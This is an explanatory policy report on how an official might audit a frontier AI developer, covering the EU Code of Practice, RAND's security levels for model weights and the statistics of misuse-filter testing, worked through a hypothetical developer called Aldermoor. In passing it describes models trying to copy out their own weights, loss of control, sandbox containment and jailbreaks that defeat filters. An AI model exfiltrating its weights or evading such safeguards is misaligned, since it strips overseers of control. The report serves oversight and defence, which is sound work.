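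The Code doesn't require outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". Models released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references, if the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to doubt their safety. This exemption should rarely help a frontier developer, because a new model that scores higher on the relevant benchmarks usually fails the comparison.

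The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have required developers to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final text, from July, requires only the independent model evaluations. An outside evaluator can now show that a filter fails against a certain attack without judging whether the developer should release the model.

### Weight security without a RAND level

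The Code's drafters came closest to adopting an outside scale in their rules on securing model weights. In the first draft, they invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at which level of risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under the third draft, developers would have to meet at least the goal of RAND's SL3, the middle of its five levels, or an equivalent. If they reasonably foresaw attacks by the more capable adversaries that RAND calls OC4, they would have to work towards SL4.

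The final text doesn't require a RAND level. Instead, each developer writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the company.

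That description sets a minimum that the developer can't lower. It closely resembles the attacker that RAND uses for SL3, so the drafters kept much of the substance of the March minimum and removed the SL3 label. It is also the closest the chapter comes to a performance standard, because a tester could hire such a team and see whether it gets in.

Above the floor, the developer has more freedom than it would have had under the March draft. The Security Goal must cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models. A company therefore has to include a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to try to steal its weights, and the official would have to dispute a company's claim that it expects no such attempt. The Code also no longer ties that forecast to a named level of protection. The final chapter cites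 RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer can compare its measures with.

The final version is stricter than the third draft about security measures. The third draft gave them as examples, but in July they became the default, so a developer that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective in another way and justify the substitute. The list includes a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check at least every six months of who and what has access. This makes part of the chapter resemble a design standard, which an auditor can check without simulating a theft.

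Outside testing of security is less certain. Developers must arrange attacks on their own defences as often as the risk warrants, but they need independent reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate, which the company will usually decide for itself. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is freely available to download. This is sensible, because thieves would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

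### What the AI Office receives

A signatory brings all this together in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, specify the safety margin, and give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Those conditions are valuable to an official. For example, a developer might write that its case depends on nobody finding a jailbreak that works across many dangerous questions. If someone then finds one, the developer has reasonable grounds to update the report and can't easily claim that nothing important has changed.

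The AI Office also gets the results of the relevant evaluations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are too few to support strong statistical conclusions, but they can show that the "harmful requests" in a filter test were far too easy to catch. The official can ask for more samples.

The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer has already sent its reasons for proceeding. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply. The AI Office may therefore begin its review when millions of people are already using the model, and a decision against the model would mean restricting or withdrawing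 it rather than delaying its release.

### Does the Code leave developers in charge?

The Code can be read as returning the judgement to the companies, since they place the tiers, define acceptable risk, choose the margin and write the threat scenarios. METR (2025) published an example framework based on the Code, with sample wording and placeholder sections. A developer could complete a document like that competently but still set its tiers too high and end up with a dangerous model.

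On a more favourable reading, the Code turns private promises into criteria that a public authority can inspect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it might shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. Before the Code, a developer could revise its threshold without telling outsiders why. A signatory must now give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving any change, with a log of what changed and why. It must also explain how its criteria keep risk acceptable, and that explanation may look weak compared with a competitor's.

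The favourable reading better describes what the text makes possible, but the Code's value in practice depends on whether the AI Office ever tells a developer that a tier is too high or a margin too thin. If officials check only that each report contains a justification, the Code will work as a filing requirement. The Code could not have avoided this problem by setting a figure for acceptable biological risk, because nobody has the evidence to defend one. But instead of letting each company choose its own format, it could have required a common unit, such as the estimated chance of a given number of deaths per year, so that officials could compare companies' tolerance for risk.

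### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but its safeguards can be judged against the same chapter as OpenAI's.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it isn't on the list of signatories. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk. It has to design its own demonstration of compliance, and the Commission has to assess that demonstration without an agreed list of what it should cover. Officials will probably look for what a Model Report would contain, and a company that leaves out the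 safety margin can expect to be asked about it. A company could in principle offer something better than the Code, such as a numerical limit on risk with independent verification.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission promised that for the first year, its AI Office would treat signatories that didn't immediately fulfil every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for breaking the Act. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect. Models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

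The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned model security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

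The Commission uses these requests to gather evidence, and receiving one is no sign that a company has broken the law. But a recipient that ignores one, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Firms that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer.

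The power to evaluate matters most for safeguards, because it lets the official replace the developer's test with a better one. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft regulation on how to use this power would let the Commission demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. In urgent cases, it could temporarily block a model on a preliminary finding of a breach. The draft also provides for independent experts, whom the AI Office will need if it wants to attack a biological misuse filter properly.

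### Guidance on who is responsible

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility inside the company. The study bases its recommendations on a legal analysis and on practices from other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for that measure.

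Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and assuring the board that risk management is adequate. The Code presumes that a signatory fulfils the measure if it adopts a particular structure, in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This presumption resembles the one in Article 40, but it covers only a measure in a voluntary code, and adopting the structure doesn't create a presumption of conformity with Article 55.

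A checklist of this kind will help an auditor find out whether someone at the company can challenge a release without risking their bonus, but not decide whether the release was safe. Officials need similar guidance far more urgently for Measure 4.1, which covers risk tiers and acceptance criteria, although that guidance would be much harder to write.

### The result for Aldermoor

Suppose Aldermoor has signed the Code. Its one-sentence statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is inadequate, because a Model Report needs a detailed justification, a safety margin and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The file also discusses only biological weapons, while the Code requires Aldermoor to assess cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation as well. The three safeguards in the file make this gap easy to miss. Omitting cyberattacks and loss of control is serious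 for a model that writes and runs code.

The ISO 27001 certificate helps less with weight security than Aldermoor's officer hoped. The third draft named it as a standard that a developer's security practices should accord with. The final chapter doesn't name it, though a recital allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as they cover the Code's provisions. Aldermoor must write a Security Goal, show that it could stop the team of ten with €1 million, and address each of the listed measures. Its encryption and restricted access will probably count towards those measures if the details match.

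The filter result can stay in the file, but Aldermoor needs to explain who attacked the filter, how hard they tried and which misuse scenario they had in mind. It also has to bring in outside evaluators or prove that it looked for them in time. The network diagram shows a sandbox, which the Code lists as a measure to stop a model from copying out its own weights. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without copying its weights is a different problem, which Aldermoor should address when it assesses cyberattacks and loss of control.

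The official can ask for all of this, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine Aldermoor for withholding it. But if Aldermoor submits a complete report, with a margin that lowers the filter's figure to 98% and a reasoned conclusion that the risk is acceptable, the Code contains no number she can use to prove the company wrong. To reject the conclusion, she would have to argue from Article 55, and she would probably want her own test of the filter first.

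## Grading the protection of model weights with RAND's five security levels

Aldermoor signed the Code, so it must show that its weights are safe from ten skilled professionals with €1 million to spend. The official can use RAND's five security levels to check that claim. Each level pairs a type of attacker with measures that should stop it. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so they can't help her judge Aldermoor's misuse filter or its sandbox.

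### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting frontier models from theft. The report draws on records of past breaches and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It first sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, skill, time, money and existing access. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

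*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might reach the weights, in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers, physical access and the recruitment of employees. Most are on the list because someone has used them in a real attack. The list also includes a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts had seen used in attacks that never became public.

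The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. According to RAND's press release (2024), for example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80% chance. The scores are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

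Finally, RAND assigned protective measures to levels. As a rule, a measure belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the route the measure blocks. Any score above 1 counts as feasible. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, for example by adding backup layers in case one protection fails.

That cut-off leaves some risk, because a score of 1 can mean an almost one-in-five chance of success, if the press release is a fair guide. Repeated attempts raise the risk, as they do with a misuse filter. If five independent groups each had a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 56%. These figures overstate the danger to a well-protected company, because the scores assume a victim with basic security and count success at one step of a theft, not the whole theft. Still, an official should ask how many attackers of a given class are likely to try,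 as well as how capable each one is.

### The five attackers

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the five attacker classes. The table pairs them with a few measures from each level's benchmark.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
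| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, attack tests by an elite outside team |
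| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that protects the weights while in use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

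The levels are unevenly spaced. The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL3 and SL4 and a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, so a company's level number is not proportional to its protection. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers both insiders and outside criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed overlap only partly.

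The higher levels also require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two would be one in a hundred, and the chance of getting through four would be one in ten thousand. These odds assume that the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all four, an attacker who takes over that account can get through all of them, so an auditor should look for shared controls before counting layers.

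### A level's definition and its benchmark

When a company claims to be at SL3, the official should ask whether it means the level's definition or its benchmark. Under the definition, the system can likely stop criminal groups and insiders. The benchmark lists the measures that experts estimate such a system needs at a minimum. The definition resembles a performance standard without a test, while the benchmark is mostly a mix of design and process standards.

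A company can have every measure on the list and still have its weights stolen. Staff may apply a measure badly, or attackers may know a route that the list doesn't cover. RAND expects capable states to have such methods, and notes that organisations that invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered serious breaches. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether the lists for the higher levels would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

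The benchmark requires tests, but their results need careful interpretation. At SL3, a well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code must attack it. A team with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three separate operations in a row about one time in 20, so three failures can't rule out a rate that high. Nobody can run a realistic test for SL5, because no company can hire 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The definition of SL5 is suitably cautious in requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

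Conversely, a company may meet the definition without a listed measure if it blocks the same route in another way. RAND therefore presents the benchmarks as information for security teams and as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expects to correct them over time. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

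SL3 has since become easier to audit. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for that level, which address 31 highly feasible attack routes. A company could introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the American standards institute NIST. An auditor can check such controls far more consistently than a short phrase such as "insider threat program".

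### Applying the scale to Aldermoor

RAND doesn't decide which attacker a company must stop, so the official has to decide that first. Aldermoor's model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The thieves who would gain most from that ability are terrorist groups, or criminals willing to sell to them, and both belong in OC3. The minimum attacker in the Code is also very close to OC3. A state that already employs weapons scientists would gain little from help meant for novices, but it might steal the model for its commercial value and then fail to guard it. The official settles on SL3 as the minimum and asks Aldermoor to explain why it does or doesn't expect a state to try to steal the model.

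She then needs to know where the weights are. The benchmarks cover five settings: training, research, use within the company, the public service, and machines that another organisation runs. Aldermoor keeps its weights on its own servers, so the last setting doesn't apply, but a copy that a research team made for an experiment needs the same protection as the one the chat application uses.

Next she compares Aldermoor's measures with the list. SL3 adds about 40 measures to those of the two lower levels. Suppose Aldermoor has everything in SL1 and SL2 and all but one of the additions. It lacks the restricted interface, which should let approved staff use the weights only through software that makes copying the weights hard. Aldermoor requires two people to approve each access, but the approved researcher can then open the weights like any other file.

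A score of 39 out of 40 doesn't show that the weights are well protected, because RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a thief tries ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, the thief succeeds about 10% of the time. If the chance on one route rises to 50%, the total rises to 54%, and even if Aldermoor closed the other nine completely, it would fall only to 50%. These figures are invented, but the weakest route would largely determine the total with most realistic figures too.

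At Aldermoor, a disgruntled researcher, one of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, could use the weak route. The two-person rule gives some protection, but the second person approves a colleague's request to work on the model and cannot see what the colleague does afterwards.

Aldermoor's officer replies that the company has an alarm for large data transfers. An alarm that nobody reads until the next morning would record the theft but not prevent it. A hardware cap on how fast data can leave the servers, one of the SL4 measures in the table, would be a much better substitute. Frontier weights can take up terabytes. If Aldermoor's file were 2 terabytes and the cap were one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The official could accept the cap once a tester with ordinary approved access had tried to copy the weights and failed.

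Until then, she should record Aldermoor as meeting SL2 and all but one of the SL3 measures, and describe the gap. "Substantially SL3" would be misleading because a reader would assume the company had protected itself against insiders. Aldermoor's ISO 27001 certificate doesn't change the result, though it may save the auditor time on items such as access reviews and staff training.

### How developers use the levels

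Judging by the policies that METR compared in December 2025, developers have adopted RAND's categories of attackers more readily than its lists of security measures. Google DeepMind used the levels most directly. Its framework set security levels "in line with the RAND framework" as goals and left the measures open because the company expected them to change. Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for its first thresholds in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. It added that the whole frontier field would have to adopt level 4.

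A model like Aldermoor's would probably need only level 2 under that scheme, and RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats. A developer can defend that choice if it thinks its other safeguards provide most of the protection or that few thieves want the model for biology, but it is one level below what the official chose for nearly the same danger. Google has signed the Code, so for its models with systemic risk it must plan for insiders and well-funded criminals in any case.

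Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described attackers instead of using RAND's levels. Its ASL-3 security standard, roughly equivalent to SL3, was meant to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so an auditor should use the list of attackers in the policy that was in force when the model was released. Microsoft required protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for its high-risk models, which is close to the definition of SL3, though Microsoft did not use that label. Magic, a developer of coding models, said it would base its measures on RAND's recommendations once its models showed dangerous abilities.

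Other policies are harder to place on the scale. xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state, while OpenAI listed practices, such as access management and several layers of defence, rather than a result. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could leave out a measure that cost too much.

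The same number can also mean different levels of protection in different frameworks. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has its own four security levels. Its level 3 should resist concerted attempts at theft with support from state programmes, which is closer to RAND's SL4 or SL5 than to SL3. Someone who compared only the numbers would wrongly conclude that a G42 model at level 3 and another developer's model at SL3 were meant to have similar protection.

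### What levels have companies reached?

Little public evidence shows which levels AI developers have reached. In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that perhaps a few advanced ones had begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that the companies don't publish this information and that the estimate was her own.

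In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

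Anthropic provides the best evidence, because it had no obvious reason to understate its security. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It also said that no leading developer had reached the level required. Since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, the admission fits the newspaper's account, although a "sophisticated" insider may be a stronger opponent than RAND had in mind.

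These accounts agree, but they may come from a small circle of people who talk to each other. None identifies the missing measures. A company "just below SL3" might have an incomplete risk register, or it might let any approved researcher take a copy of the weights. An official who wants to rely on a reported level should ask for the assessment behind it, including who did it and which definition of the level they used.

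### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A thief can also steal the techniques and design methods used to build a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, so a few good ideas can replace a great deal of hardware. The researchers held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and, starting from RAND's earlier list, identified 44 attack routes, six of them specific to algorithmic insights.

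Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, grade how well a company protects its ideas against the same five attackers used in the levels for weights. A company first needs a suitable level for its weights and then adds measures for its ideas, but the two levels need not match. For example, it might aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights.

Weights are a huge file that a company can keep in a few places, whereas an insight may fit into a short conversation. The central protection for insights is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. ISL3 includes separate networks and formal rules for classifying information. At ISL4 and ISL5, companies might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally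 give something away at a conference or a party.

The new levels are less useful to an official than the ones for weights, because each company decides which ideas deserve protection. For Aldermoor's biological threshold, the weights matter more, because whoever steals them has a working model immediately, while a stolen training method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Cheap techniques for improving a finished model are an exception, since a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download. If a developer's model could automate AI research, its methods might deserve as much protection as its weights.

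### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 report concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work.

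The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning that it lists only what a company must add to or change in NIST's catalogue. The web edition from the SL5 Task Force (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. RAND has far more controls for SL3, 262, because the draft concentrates on things that a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The draft states that SL5 needs many other controls as well, so a company could not claim SL5 just by meeting all 43.

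The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of gaps in existing standards, also recommends building on a proven baseline, such as NIST's catalogue of controls. Companies that already use the catalogue can see what a new standard adds, and auditors already know how to check the existing controls.

Under the draft, a company would keep its critical work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside that network, and physical limits on bandwidth would prevent anyone from sending them out quickly. Staff would carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could rule out training a model across several sites, and they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help. The draft treats a model that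 tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it has no measures specific to that danger yet.

Part of SL5 may be achievable sooner than the draft's timetable suggests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. They would not suit Aldermoor's chat application, which thousands of people reach over the internet.

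### Objections to the levels

Critics can fairly object that companies grade themselves. Any company can announce that it has reached SL3, because nobody licenses the label. The benchmarks call for outside reviews from SL2 upwards, but the company hires the reviewers and need not publish what they find. A separate RAND study treats verification as one of the four foundations of a compliance regime, and the levels have no such regime behind them. For now, the levels are useful because they make a company's claim specific enough to dispute. If Aldermoor claims SL3, the official can ask to see the restricted interface, whereas a claim of "industry-leading security" would give her little to ask about.

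A more serious objection to the upper levels is that they require a company to cut off networks, restrict who can work with the weights, and accept slower research. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart supports SL5 but warned that the strict separation of information used in secret government programmes would make AI companies unacceptably slow. A company that accepts these restrictions alone may also fall behind a rival that doesn't, which is probably why Google DeepMind wanted the whole field to adopt level 4 together.

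One answer is to prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and vetting, so that American companies could move to SL5 if it became strategically important. This would spare researchers the daily burden for now, but someone has to recognise in time that SL5 has become worth it. If a state steals the weights while a company is spending six months switching to SL5, better security afterwards won't get them back. Cost is a good reason to think carefully about which models need SL4 or SL5, but it doesn't justify calling a model secure against states when it isn't. If a company can't afford the level its model needs, an official should ask it whether it should be training that model at all.

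The objection is much weaker for SL3. RAND estimates that implementing its 262 controls would take six to 12 months, which suggests that a well-funded developer can reach that level without reorganising its research. Aldermoor could build the missing interface in less time than it took to train the model.

The levels also offer little once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download. RAND excludes such models, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. But a developer still has to protect the weights until it publishes them, or a thief could release them first. It also has to judge beforehand whether the model is too dangerous to publish, because it can't recall the copies later. Developers seem to do this poorly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight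 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches that the paper proposes, and most met none.

Open models can also weaken the case for guarding closed ones. The Code, for example, exempts a model once a more capable one is free to download. If an open model were as helpful with biological weapons as Aldermoor's, securing Aldermoor's weights to SL3 would do little to reduce that danger. Thiergart argues that data centres would still need protection from sabotage after rivals catch up, but the threat in Aldermoor's file is different. The official should ask Aldermoor to compare its model with the best open ones on the biological tests. If the open models are clearly worse, protecting the weights keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation until they catch up.

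## Judging safeguards that have no agreed scale

The official can record Aldermoor's weight security as "SL2 and all but one of the SL3 measures", and a colleague elsewhere would know what she meant. She has no such shorthand for the misuse filter or the sandbox. She can consult management standards, testing methods and public rankings, but none of them specifies how often a safeguard may fail before the risk is too high.

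### Why misuse filters have no security levels

RAND could grade the security of model weights by attacker because a thief's skill and budget limit what the thief can do, and each group that wants the weights has to steal them itself. But a jailbreak that took an expert months to find may take a novice seconds to copy. If a filter were graded as stopping only amateurs, that grade would no longer be valid once a professional posted a working prompt online.

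The system the filter protects also keeps changing. When a developer releases a new model, retrains its classifiers or adds a tool, the old refusal rate may no longer apply. Even if the rate stays the same, the risk can rise because each answer from a more capable model helps an attacker more. Encryption, by contrast, works the same way whichever model it protects.

Developers haven't agreed on an acceptable failure rate either. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* says that members test their safeguards individually and in combination, then decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The report calls the state of these safeguards "nascent". All the members name advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, but the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier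 AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds and developing safeguards for these attacks can be challenging.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST ask for

Aldermoor's officer offers to get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which at least concerns AI. The standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The organisation must also justify which of the standard's listed controls it uses and which it leaves out.

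The organisation also sets its own objectives, so Aldermoor could aim to stop 95% of harmful requests and meet its objective by stopping 96%. The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. It should make auditors more competent and consistent, but they still certify the management system, not the filter. The certificate is therefore good evidence that Aldermoor followed the standard, weak evidence that the filter works, and no evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

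NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer that takes the measuring seriously will produce evidence about whether its safeguards work, but NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. According to *NIST AI 600-1*, an online guide to that profile, the profile doesn't cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

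The second public draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to what the official needs, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST describes the contents as voluntary best practices, so a developer that ignores them doesn't break any rule, but they can help her judge whether Aldermoor tested its filter sensibly.

The closest American work on containment is NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The initiative supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols, and research into how agents can prove their identity. This research may eventually help with containment, because a computer that can recognise an agent can refuse it access. But the initiative sets no level of containment for developers to reach, and it leaves open all three questions about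 Aldermoor's sandbox.

### What 300 clean attempts can prove

Suppose Aldermoor improves its filter, and testers then try 300 times to get help with a biological weapon without success. The officer wants to write that the filter's failure rate is zero.

If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a test with no successes rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%. The usual shortcut for finding this limit when no attempt succeeds is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, here 3/300.

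If the public then makes 100,000 harmful attempts, up to about 1,000 could succeed at a 1% rate. To lower that limit to 10, Aldermoor would need 30,000 test attempts with no successes.

These figures are too optimistic if the attempts aren't independent, and in practice they rarely are. The testers may have tried ten techniques in 30 wordings each. If the filter recognises a technique regardless of wording, Aldermoor has in effect made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%.

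Real attackers also learn from each other. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a jailbreak that then works on three quarters of all requests. A test of 300 attempts has a 74% chance of missing it. If someone found it after 1,000 real attempts, everyone used it from then on, and Aldermoor didn't fix the flaw, about 74,000 of the remaining 99,000 attempts would succeed. The officer's bound of 1,000 successes would be too low by a factor of more than 70, even though the testers reported their results honestly.

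The official should therefore ask how many different techniques the testers used, and whether they could build on a partial success as an attacker would. She should also ask how quickly Aldermoor can repair the filter, because in this example the damage depends far more on the speed of repair than on the measured failure rate.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the abilities and safeguards of frontier models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and justifies why all this is sufficient. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it. Aldermoor's file falls short at the first step because it never names an attacker.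 The principles would improve the test, but the institute's summary contains no pass mark, and the method does not cover theft of the model.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) connects a test of safeguards to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example measures how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work, instead of the share of requests that get through.

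Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward a weapon. Paid testers, who should be more skilled than the average novice attacker, then try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each tester obtains and how long it takes. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the tester continues, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account to the tester's total.

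Suppose a novice could get all the necessary answers from an unprotected model in 10 days, and getting round the safeguards adds 40 days. The novice then has the same chance of success after 50 days as they would have had after 10 days with the unprotected model. Someone who gives up after 30 days gets only some of the answers.

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

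Suppose, using invented figures, that novices make 20 attempts a year and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. A model without safeguards raises the chance to 1% and the expected toll to 2,000. With safeguards, the chance is 0.15% and the expected toll is 300. The safeguards remove nearly all of the extra risk, but releasing the model still adds 100 expected deaths a year.

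In the example safety case, the developer compares the added risk with a threshold it chose itself. This method doesn't establish whether 100 is acceptable, but it does give the official a number, whereas the Code of Practice would have allowed Aldermoor to describe the risk as "moderate" instead.

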